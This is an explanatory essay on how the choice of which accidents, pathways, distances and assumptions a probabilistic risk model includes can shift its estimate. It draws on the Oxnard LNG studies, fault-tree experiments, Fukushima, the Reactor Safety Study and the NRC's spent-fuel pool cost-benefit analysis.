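# How interested parties shape risk estimates through model structure and scope

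## What a risk model contains and where interests can enter

A risk model describes the ways harm could happen, with a likelihood and a consequence for each. Engineers build such models for nuclear reactors, chemical plants and spacecraft, and banks build them for their loans and trades. In the last few years, people have begun to build them for advanced AI. The engineering version is called probabilistic risk analysis. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Bedford and Cooke, 2001) traces its basic methods to the American aerospace programme of the 1960s, and its first full-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

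Regulators rely on risk models when they decide what to allow, so the people who build or fund the models often have a stake in the results. An interested party might shade the probabilities, but since about 1980 a number of writers have argued that interests also enter earlier, when someone decides which accidents the model includes and where it stops. Some make the stronger claim that these early choices affect the result more than the individual numbers do.

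### The parts of a risk model

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which asks three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the set of all triplets. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites their paper for the idea that an analyst must compute both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario.

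If risk is a list, whoever writes the list settles part of the risk before anyone estimates a number. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its report on the Fukushima nuclear accident, also requires the list to be complete, meaning that it includes all the triplets or all the important ones, but the analyst still decides which ones are important.

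Analysts mostly use two kinds of diagram to write the list. An event tree starts from an initiating event, the first departure from normal running that the model considers, such as a flood or a loss of power, and branches at each safeguard. After a loss of power, for example, the tree branches on whether the diesel generator starts and, if it doesn't, on whether the operators restore power before the batteries run down. Each branch has a conditional probability, meaning the probability of that outcome given everything earlier on the route. A route that ends in harm is a failure pathway.

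A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst picks one failure, such as "no backup power", and works down to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins faults when any one of them is enough. In a large study, the fault trees typically supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees. When failure records are sparse, the analyst instead asks an expert to estimate the probability, usually through a set procedure, and the estimate is called an elicited probability.

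The total frequency of harm is then a sum with one term for each failure pathway:

F = Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × … × pᵢₙ

Here fᵢ is how often the initiating event of pathway i occurs in a year, and the p's are the conditional probabilities of the events that follow it. An initiating event that can lead to harm by several routes contributes one term for each route.

A risk model's structure is everything in it except its numbers. Screening drops events or pathways before detailed analysis because someone judges them negligible or out of scope, which deletes terms from the formula's sum. A boundary condition is something the analyst takes as given, which fixes one of the p's at 0 or 1. For example, TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, modelled the loss of all ordinary power, but its analysts treated each reactor unit separately and assumed that a neighbouring unit could supply electricity.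 The National Research Council notes that this assumption failed for Units 1, 2 and 3 in March 2011.

Scope is the range of systems, causes, harms, places and times that an assessment covers, and it also determines where the multiplication ends. Nuclear analysts distinguish three levels of study. A Level 1 study stops at damage to the reactor core, so even a well-executed one does not estimate deaths. A Level 2 study continues to the release of radioactive material, and a Level 3 study also estimates the resulting injuries, deaths and economic losses.

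### An example with three pathways

Suppose a plant has three failure pathways, all leading to the same harm.

| Pathway | Initiating event, per year | Probability that harm follows | Harm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | | | 1.2 in 10,000 |

If the analyst drops pathway C, the total falls to 2 in 100,000, a sixth of what it was, without any change to the remaining figures. A reviewer could check all four of them against the best available data and find nothing wrong. To get the same reduction by lowering all six original figures evenly, the analyst would have to cut each by about 59%, which a reviewer with failure records ought to notice. The analyst can also remove pathway C's contribution less visibly, by keeping it on the list and adding a boundary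 condition that operators always catch the fault in time. This sets the pathway's last probability to zero, but the list still looks complete.

This example assigns most of the risk to C by design. Dropping A or B instead lowers the total by only 8%. An omission therefore lowers the estimate greatly when the missing pathway carries most of the risk, and an outsider can't tell whether it does without estimating the risk from the pathway the analyst left out.

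Changing a model's numbers can also alter its estimate greatly, and structure does not always matter more. Lowering each of six conditional probabilities in a single pathway by 20% multiplies their product by 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, which is almost a fourfold cut. With eight links it would be a sixfold cut, as large as the loss of pathway C, and a 20% change in any one figure may well be within the real uncertainty. Someone willing to make a blatant change does not need a long chain. A 1983 study for the US Air Force put the chance that the space shuttle's solid rocket booster would fail at 1 in 35 per launch. According to Bedford and Cooke, NASA's management rejected the estimate and relied on its own engineering judgment, which gave 1 in 100,000. Replacing that one number lowered the estimate by a factor of nearly 3,000.

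To account for missing pathways, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row called "other" to the table, to hold every scenario not listed elsewhere. They were answering critics of the Reactor Safety Study, who had complained that no finite list can cover the infinitely many possible accidents, so that the danger lies in whatever nobody thought of. Analysts would estimate the row's frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, using as evidence the fact that nothing in the row has happened yet. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook, still describes the extra row as common practice.

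That evidence is weak for rare events. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in T years of operation, the 95% upper limit on its yearly frequency is about 3/T. A thousand plant-years without an unlisted accident would therefore limit the "other" row to 3 in 1,000 a year, which is 25 times the total for the three listed pathways. Lowering the limit to that total would take 25,000 plant-years without one. Until then, the figure in the row comes mostly from the analyst's prior beliefs, which preferences can influence as easily as any other part of the model.

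They also argued that incompleteness can't count against any one course of action, because the analysis of every alternative is also incomplete. This argument works if the lists fall short by similar amounts, but it fails if an applicant writes a short list for its own plant and a long one for the alternative.

Their boldest claim was that two rational beings with identical evidence must assess the risk identically, but the paper applies this to the frequencies that observers assign to scenarios already on the list. The claim would leave no room for interests if it held for whole risk models, but two analysts can agree on the frequencies of scenarios A and B when only one of them has listed scenario C.

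### Two kinds of bias

Psychologists and decision analysts classify errors of judgment by whether desires influence them. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the correct answer under a formal rule, such as the rules of probability. A motivational bias occurs when the desirability or undesirability of an event, outcome or choice influences the judgment. One of their examples is a contractor who underestimates costs to win a bid. But a motivational bias need not be conscious, since they also include software teams that are too optimistic about how long their project will take even when nobody is pressing them and they gain nothing by misstating it.

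The definition of cognitive bias fits probabilities better than model structure because it requires a correct answer to measure error against. No formal rule gives the correct number of pathways for a model of a gas terminal, so it is hard to say how far a list of pathways is in error, and harder to say why. The same taxonomy nonetheless classifies overlooking an important variable as a cognitive bias.

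### Who has argued that interests enter through framing

Lathrop and Linnerooth (1981), in *The Role of Risk Assessment in a Political Decision Process*, followed an attempt to build a liquefied natural gas terminal on the California coast. They concluded that how a risk study is used in the political debate largely determines what the study contains. They compared three studies of one proposed site, the port city of Oxnard.

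The applicant's consultants modelled ship collisions, tank ruptures and the spread of gas clouds in some detail and called the risk "extremely low". They gave the worst case, 113,000 deaths, a yearly probability of one in 710 septendecillion. The staff of the Federal Power Commission, which had to rule on the application, used a simpler analysis that treated ship accidents as the only significant source of risk. They assumed that all such accidents would happen at or beyond the end of the terminal's long pier, and calculated that neither the flammable gas nor the heat of a fire would travel the length of the pier. They called the risk negligible and gave no figure. The city's consultants mapped 26 accidents, with up to 70,000 people inside the danger zone, but gave no probabilities. They then combined the most pessimistic assumptions from the other studies to get 5.74 expected deaths a year,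 380 times the applicant's estimate.

Structure does not explain the whole factor of 380, because the input numbers also differed, some of them wildly. The city's consultants pointed out that the federal staff had used a probability of ship collision more than 5,600 times the applicant's. This had little effect on the federal conclusion, because the staff had placed every accident too far offshore to hurt anyone on land, however often ships collided. Lathrop and Linnerooth observe that the staff offered no analysis to defend counting only ship accidents.

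Kunreuther (1982), a colleague at the same institute, made a milder point in *Risk*. He noticed that some assessments of gas terminals are based on the small chance of a catastrophe, while others present the worst case with little attention to how likely it is. He wrote that how large a loss looks depends on "where one sits". But he was describing how different parties make decisions, and did not accuse any of them of shaping the models.

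Philosophers took up the subject about ten years later and wrote mostly about values, which people have whether or not they stand to gain. *Value Assumptions in Risk Assessment* (1991) examined one dispute and argued that opposing assessments follow the dominant values of the assessors, whether they are scientists or ordinary citizens. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) divided an assessment into identifying the hazard, estimating the harm and judging whether it is acceptable. She used a case from energy policy to show that different value judgments in the first two stages can lead to radically different conclusions in the last. That comes close to the argument about structure, but most of her book deals with acceptability.

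Otway and von Winterfeldt (1992), in *Expert Judgment in Risk Analysis and Management*, are less direct. They sorted expert judgment into four categories, described pitfalls from three case studies, and observed that judgment had always played a part in analysis, often unrecognised. In their summary, they called for openness and documentation so that others could review the judgments, and they did not single out any interested party.

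Shrader-Frechette (1994) wrote in *Science, environmental risk assessment, and the frame problem* that whoever frames a question often controls the answer. Her example was the US Department of Energy's plan for a permanent nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 1992 a team working for the department reported that the site was suitable, although the fourteen outside scientists who reviewed the work had said that there was not enough information to accept or reject the site. The department's siting guidelines did not allow a finding of "no decision", so if the evidence did not show the site to be unsuitable, the team took it to support at least a lower-level finding of suitability. A lack of information could therefore lead to approval without changing any probability. Shrader-Frechette's funding was also tied to one side of the dispute. Her acknowledgments list support from Nevada's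 nuclear waste office under a federal grant, and a survey she cites found that more than 80% of Nevadans did not want the store.

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* says that the judgments analysts make at each step, from formulating the problem to choosing which outcomes to consider, become "lightning rods for conflict" when the affected parties find them unacceptable. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that control over the definition of risk brings control over the rational solution, and he called defining risk "an exercise in power".

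This supports the claim that framing matters and that interested parties have a chance to use it. The Oxnard case can't show whether framing matters more than the probabilities, because the three teams used both different structures and different numbers.

### Three explanations for a missing pathway

When a model omits a pathway and the model's sponsor benefits from the omission, there are at least three possible explanations, which look the same from outside. The first is deliberate omission, where the analyst knows that the pathway matters and leaves it out because of what it would do to the result. The second is unconscious preference, where the analyst sincerely believes the reasons for leaving it out but would have examined them more closely if the pathway had moved the estimate the other way. The third is honest simplification, where the analyst would have dropped the pathway whatever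 its effect, because it seemed small or there was no method for it. Plain oversight also belongs in this third group, since it doesn't depend on wanting a particular answer.

Honest omissions are very common. In the research that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt review, both experts and laypeople came up with few hypotheses compared with an exhaustive set, and overestimated how complete their sets were. A missing pathway is therefore almost no evidence of motive, even when the omission suits the sponsor.

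Documents can reveal deliberate omission if they show that somebody saw the unwelcome result and then removed its source. Examples are an early draft that still includes the pathway, a calculation that someone ran and then shelved, or an instruction from a manager. NASA provides a case, although it dropped a whole analysis rather than one pathway. It gave a respectable reason for rejecting numerical safety goals for the shuttle, which was that managers treat such numbers as facts when they are really subjective evaluations. Bedford and Cooke also report that when General Electric estimated the chance of landing a man on the moon at under 5%, the NASA administrator felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and disbanded the effort. The order of events matters more here than the stated reason, which may have been sincere.

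An unconscious preference leaves no such documents, because the analyst has nothing to hide. Only a pattern can reveal it, such as omissions across many models that favour each model's sponsor more often than chance would explain. Similar work by the same analysts for clients with opposite interests would be better evidence. A weaker test, within a single model, is whether the analysts demanded more evidence for including things that raise the estimate than for including things that lower it. At Oxnard, the applicant's consultants produced a low estimate and the city's produced a high one, as one would expect if interests were at work. But the federal staff, who had no commercial interest in the terminal, also produced a low estimate, and three studies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

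The best evidence for honest simplification is a written screening rule, fixed before anyone knew the results and applied in both directions. The evidence is stronger if the analysts also made a rough upper estimate of what they dropped, or if people with the opposite stake left out the same things. The timing of the rule matters a great deal because someone who had already seen the results could choose a threshold for its effect on the total. In the three-pathway example, a rule to ignore initiating events rarer than 1 in 500 a year sounds neutral because it treats every pathway alike, but it removes both B and C and divides the total by twelve.

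The motive may also belong to someone other than the analyst. The team at Yucca Mountain followed guidelines that already ruled out "no decision", so its members could have been honest and still produced the answer the guidelines favoured. A sponsor can get a similar effect by hiring consultants whose sincere habits of simplification happen to suit it. In both cases, an investigation of the analysts would rightly clear them but miss the choice of guidelines or consultants that shaped the result.

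## Leaving out initiating events and failure pathways

An omission can enter a risk model at several steps, and each later step makes it harder to see. For example, analysts studying a nuclear plant on a coast where large tsunamis are rare begin by listing initiating events, using operating records, earlier studies of similar plants and their own imagination. They may never consider a flood from the sea if no plant in the records has had one. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites research in which people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as roughly the worst they needed to worry about.

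Even if somebody lists the flood, it can still be screened out. An analyst gives it a rough frequency, perhaps based on the wave height that the plant's designers assumed decades earlier, and crosses it off if the frequency falls below a cut-off. The team then builds trees only for the events that remain. If the flood has been crossed off, the fault tree for "no backup power" will include generators that fail to start, dirty fuel and maintenance mistakes, but not flooding. It also won't show that the generators, the switchgear and the pumps all stand on the same low ground. The model therefore treats their failures as independent, which makes losing all of them at once look far rarer than it is.

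Finally, the team adds up the pathways and reports a total, usually with a range around it. They get the range by varying the numbers in the pathways they kept, so it doesn't cover the flood either. A sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change one input at a time and see how the total changes, also misses the flood because the model has no input for it. Uncertainty about how much risk lies in pathways outside the model is called completeness uncertainty. Readers can't work out its size from a total such as 2 in 100,000 a year, which looks the same whether the analysts showed that the flood was negligible, forgot about it or took it out.

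### The car that fails to start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a test of whether people notice such gaps. They used a fault tree for a familiar problem, a car that won't start. The complete tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief), each listing specific faults, and a seventh called "all other problems".

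In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, 93 college students saw the complete tree, 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned all three groups that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches they saw.

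A student who noticed that branches were missing from the tree would have assigned those failures to "all other problems". Students with the complete tree attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief together and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14% on average.

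| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" in the complete tree | What it should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group assigned only about 6 of the 39 missing percentage points to the catch-all branch for unlisted causes, and the second assigned about 15 of 53. They spread the rest over the other branches still shown, which raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2% in the first group. The battery would get the same share if the three missing branches were deleted and everything else was scaled up to fill 100%, so on average these students answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist.

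A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw pruned trees judged starting failures, from all causes together, to be less likely. The second finding matters more for risk estimates because a regulator usually acts on the total likelihood of failure, not on each cause's share of it.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the figures suggest they may have done slightly better. Compared with the 13 mechanics who saw a complete tree, those who saw the pruned tree moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, so the exact difference doesn't mean much. In a later replication, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the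 subject were also more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that how a tree divides its contents affects judgment even when nothing is missing. When they split one branch into two, people gave the two together a larger share than they had given the original branch. An analyst who splits operator error into five branches and groups all external hazards into one may therefore get higher expert estimates for operator error without omitting anything or changing any numbers.

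Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested three explanations for why people fail to adjust for missing branches. The first was availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a diagram that omits a cause doesn't help them think of it. The second was ambiguity. A corroded battery cable could belong under "battery" or "starting system", so people may file a cause from a missing branch under a visible one. The third was credibility, meaning that people reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes.

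To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the categories were unclear. Participants had definite expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall. Telling readers that the applicant paid for the tree might help if the shortfall came from trusting the person who drew it, but it won't help them think of a missing cause.

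These experiments help explain why omissions go unnoticed, but they do not show motive, since no participant stood to gain from a low estimate of battery trouble. If anything, the results make motive harder to infer, because the people who build a tree also have to think of causes that nobody has put in front of them. The results also bear on Kaplan and Garrick's proposed remedy, a single extra row covering all scenarios not listed elsewhere. When accident records are too short to settle the figure in that row, somebody has to estimate it, and students and mechanics both made this kind of estimate far too low.

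### Blackout and tsunami at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level. The main buildings stood at 10 metres. The water destroyed emergency diesel generators, seawater pumps and electrical wiring, and three reactors melted down. Both the initiating event and the long power failure that followed had been candidates for Japanese safety analysis for years, and the official inquiries found records of how they were left out.

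A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power, from both the grid and the backup generators. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission explicitly ruled out the need to consider a prolonged one when it reviewed its design guidelines in 1990, according to the civilian-led Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) states that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) told operators they could ignore station blackouts, on the grounds that one was unlikely and that other safeguards existed. NISA then asked the companies for a report justifying the omission. The agency failed to respond to several requests for this evidence, and the parliamentary commission got it only by using its legal power to demand documents.

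This is stronger evidence than anything from the Oxnard gas terminal because it shows the order of events. In honest screening, someone estimates a risk before deciding whether to drop it. Here the regulator decided first, and the companies that would have had to pay for extra protection wrote up the reasons afterwards, so their report can't have led to the decision. But the request doesn't prove that officials privately thought a blackout was likely. They gave two reasons when they told the operators, and may have believed both. Regulators also ask companies for technical arguments simply because the companies have the data.

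The gap in Japan's plans for severe accidents extended beyond blackouts. The plans covered internal causes, such as operator error, but not external ones, including earthquakes and tsunamis. Japan has many of both, so the omission is hard to explain as a failure of imagination. Since 1991, the safety authorities had let plant operators set these measures. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that when regulators moved towards binding rules after 2010, the operators lobbied through their trade federation to delay the rules. According to the commission, they wanted to avoid lawsuits and modifications that would interrupt existing reactors.

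Some people who worked within the rules needed no motive to leave out an event. In a ten-year review of the disaster, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the authorities anticipate certain events and write requirements for them. Operators then aim to meet those requirements and believe that they have achieved safety once they do. An engineer trained in such a system could leave out a long blackout in good faith because a guideline allowed it.

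The tsunami was left out of the analysis in a different way. TEPCO began building the plant in 1967 based on the seismology of the time, and researchers later warned repeatedly that larger waves were possible. From 2006, TEPCO and NISA shared information that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, and that one larger than the standard estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core.

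In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated how high a tsunami could be at Fukushima Daiichi. They used a 2002 assessment by a government earthquake panel, which had concluded that a great tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, and got waves of up to 15.7 metres. The Japanese government's committee of inquiry reported that TEPCO's management did not build defences in response, and decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. TEPCO gave the figure to NISA on March 7, 2011, four days before the accident.

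Sending a surprising result to outside specialists is normally good practice, but the society already had a standard method for estimating tsunami heights, and the National Diet of Japan's commission found that the power companies had been improperly involved in choosing it. NISA had accepted the method without checking its validity. The commission also accused TEPCO of treating probability inconsistently. The company used what the commission called a biased calculation to show that a large tsunami was improbable, yet objected that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to serve as a basis for tsunami safety. TEPCO thus relied on probability only when itSupported leaving the tsunami out, which is the same asymmetry a reviewer would look for within a single model.

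TEPCO's review of earthquake safety followed a similar course. After the guidelines changed in 2006, the company submitted interim reports that covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important safety installations. NISA accepted the first of these reports in 2009. While preparing them, TEPCO learned that the plant needed many reinforcements. The full review was due in June 2009, but the company privately moved the deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake struck, it had added no reinforcements to Units 1 to 3.

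Some of the commission's conclusions rely on hindsight. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The documents show only that TEPCO and the regulator knew what a tsunami above ground level would do, and that TEPCO had a calculation that gave a tsunami of that height. They don't show that anybody expected one soon, or that most specialists accepted the 2002 assessment. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because it did not consider that assessment reliable enough to oblige them to stop the reactors.

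Other conduct by NISA and TEPCO would look bad even if the tsunami had never come. NISA kept no records of its instructions to reconsider the tsunami assumptions and did not make them public, so outsiders could not have known that the assumptions were in question. TEPCO took no protective steps while it waited for further study. The commission also found that when tsunamis came up, TEPCO considered whether the risk might force it to suspend its reactors or weaken its position in court, but ignored the risk to the public. This is good evidence that the company's interests affected the omission, but it does not show whether the influence was conscious. Kurokawa thought that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same, which suggests that at least some of those involved sincerely believed the omission was justified.

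### The Reactor Safety Study

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) also had a sponsor with a stake in the answer. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned it when its programme was "mired in controversy", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory work and published the final version. Two years later, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and included both past critics and past defenders of it.

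The study's team had concluded that several kinds of initiating event contributed almost nothing to the total risk. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were "unconvinced" that this was true of fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error. They also judged that the study dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had recently caused such a failure. It damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the cables controlling the plant's safety systems ran close together.

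Despite these gaps, Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Some of its errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which the staff at Browns Ferry had also demonstrated. Regulators' habit of assuming the worst had also influenced the values the team chose for uncertain quantities. The reviewers were sure only that the study's error bands were too narrow. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think the study's team had overstated or understated the risk, but that they had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

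The limits of the available methods explain the omissions from the trees better than interest does. An analyst aiming for a low estimate would not usually make so many errors that raised it. The study also produced the unwelcome finding that human error and small leaks of reactor coolant were important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. The analysts lacked a suitable method for fire. Fault trees and event trees handle events that either happen or don't, whereas fires vary in size, and it matters how soon someone puts them out. Researchers were still extending the trees to cover such cases in 1978. Before the study began, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

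The Executive Summary is harder to excuse on those grounds. The main report systematically calculated delayed cancers, genetic defects and land contamination for the first time, but the summary, by far the part most read by the public and policymakers, did not adequately convey the full extent of these consequences. Lack of a method can't explain this, because the results were in the volumes being summarised. Lewis and colleagues didn't allege a motive, and called the whole study "a conscientious and honest effort". If the sponsor did influence the study, the evidence is more likely to be in the summary than in the trees.

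The regulator, the NRC, accepted much of the criticism in a policy statement, NRC (1979). It withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, conceded less. It argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* that the numerical results were most likely quite pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. That bound holds only if it covers the pathways the study missed as well as those it counted. Inside the Atomic Energy Commission, Muntzing had earlier reported in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the regulatory staff found some of the consequence calculations optimistic but agreed that the risk was very low. The institutions with a stake in the result mostly accepted the low estimate, though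 one of them also pointed out errors in its own favour.

Members of Lewis's group disagreed about how much risk the missing pathways might add. Some thought the pathways could multiply the study's total by a small factor at most. They reasoned that serious accidents usually have precursors, and that several hundred reactor-years had produced no unlisted ones, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the total probability of all sequences, known and unknown, was well below the limit set by experience. The 300 or so reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors could exclude only melt rates above about 1 in 100 a year, by the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the years without an event.

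Six months after the review, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant had escaped through a valve that stuck open, and the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem. The study had included this kind of accident, listing both small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, but the regulator had not acted on it.

### When leaving something out is sound

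Every risk model leaves out nearly all the ways a system could fail. Lewis and colleagues estimated that a real reactor has perhaps billions of possible routes from a first fault to a final outcome, and no team can examine them all. A critic can therefore always find a missing pathway, so an omission is not enough on its own to discredit a model.

Lewis and colleagues accepted this. They wrote that an analysis can't be mathematically complete, but analysts should be able to show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted". They counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Under this standard, the analyst has to give a rough upper limit for what is missing, and a critic who names a pathway has to give some reason to think it is large.

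The limit has to apply to the combined risk of everything the analyst dropped. Suppose a team drops 200 pathways because each contributes at most 1% of the reported total. Each omission looks harmless, but together the dropped pathways could add twice the reported total, making the true risk three times as high as reported. The WASH-1400 team said it had checked the sum of its known improbable sequences and found it small. Lewis and colleagues had no reason to doubt this, but they had not verified it independently.

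Screening also goes wrong when the upper limit assumes that safeguards fail independently but a single event can disable them together. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years, and an analyst might reasonably drop the pathway. But if a once-in-1,000-years flood knocks out the grid connection and both generators, total power loss is about 100 times as frequent as calculated, even though every figure in the calculation was correct. Analysts therefore have to check whether the safeguards share a room, a cable route or low ground before dropping a pathway.

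A short record is a poor reason to drop a rare natural hazard. After a century without a flood, analysts can rule out, at 95% confidence, only floods that occur more often than about once in 33 years. Geological evidence can extend the record much further back, but then the decision to include the hazard depends on which geologists the analysts believe, and interested parties can argue about that for years.

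A decision to leave an event out of a model can also go out of date. When TEPCO began building Fukushima Daiichi, the area had a reputation for low seismic activity and no history of earthquake damage, so designing for a modest tsunami may have been an honest simplification. By 2008 the company had on file a calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami. An honest omission can become a motivated one, even if the model stays the same, when the model's owner declines to reconsider it because including the event would now be expensive. To detect this, an investigator needs to know when the owner last reviewed the omitted events, and whether new evidence that would raise the estimate prompted a review as quickly as evidence that would lower it.

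## Setting limits and assumed conditions

A pathway can stay in a risk model and still add very little to the estimated risk. Analysts can reduce the estimated harm by counting only deaths and not lost homes, only damage within a certain distance, or only what happens in the first few days. They can reduce the estimated frequency by restricting the causes, for example by including fires started by earthquakes but not those started by saboteurs. They can also add a boundary condition, such as the assumption that operators always respond in time.

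To find such a reduction, a reader has to look up how far from the plant the analysts counted damage or how quickly they assumed a pilot would react.

### The 50-mile limit on spent-fuel fires

Nuclear plants store used fuel under water because it keeps producing heat for years. American plant owners built pools for one or two reactor cores' worth of fuel because they expected to send it away for reprocessing. Large-scale reprocessing never happened, so the owners fitted denser racks, which raised the capacity of some pools about fivefold. If an earthquake cracked a crowded pool and the water drained out, the fuel could overheat and catch fire. Owners can reduce the danger by moving fuel that has cooled for more than five years into dry casks, at a cost of about $50 million per pool.

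After the Fukushima accident, staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, studied whether to require plants to move spent fuel from pools to dry casks sooner. According to the National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks*, they began with one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and an earthquake of a size that occurs about once in 60,000 years. If emergency measures failed, a release from a crowded pool would on average displace 4.1 million people from 9,400 square miles, compared with 81,000 people from 170 square miles for one holding less fuel.

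In 2013 the staff extended the analysis to 94 pools. NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013) gives the corrected results by type of pool. For pools like those at Fukushima, the transfer would bring benefits worth $7 million per pool and cost $52 million. The benefits were also well below the costs for the other types, and the staff recommended closing the matter.

The benefit is the harm avoided per fire multiplied by the chance of a fire. In *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, the Princeton physicists von Hippel and Schoeppner recalculate it using the staff's own figures. They report that one of the staff's side calculations put the average harm avoided at about $700 billion per fire. The staff estimated the chance of such a fire at about 1 in 200,000 per reactor per year, or about 1 in 10,000 over the 21 years that remained on the average licence. The expected benefit is therefore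 about $70 million per pool, more than the transfer would cost.

The staff's official base case gave $6.6 million. Von Hippel and Schoeppner trace the tenfold gap to three assumptions. The staff ignored all harm more than 50 miles from the plant. They valued each rem of radiation dose avoided at $2,000, a figure the NRC had not updated since 1995. They discounted future benefits by 7% a year.

The published tables are detailed enough to separate these effects. The table below averages the results over the 94 pools. The figure for the distance limit alone is the National Academies' result for changing both the distance limit and the dose value, minus the effect of the higher dose value.

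| Change to the base case | Average benefit per pool | Share of average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.6 million | 13% |
| Value each rem at $4,000 | $8.1 million | 16% |
| Discount at 2% a year | $11.8 million | 23% |
| Count harm beyond 50 miles | about $28 million | about 56% |
| Count harm beyond 50 miles and value each rem at $4,000 | $39 million | 80% |

The distance limit had by far the largest effect. In the staff's own modelling of a large release at Peach Bottom, 91% of the evacuated land and 84% of the displaced people were outside the 50-mile circle. The staff applied the same limit to both options, but it excluded most of the harm only for the crowded pool. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,850 square miles, so the 170 square miles that a thinned-out pool would contaminate could easily fit inside it, but the 9,400 from a crowded pool could not.

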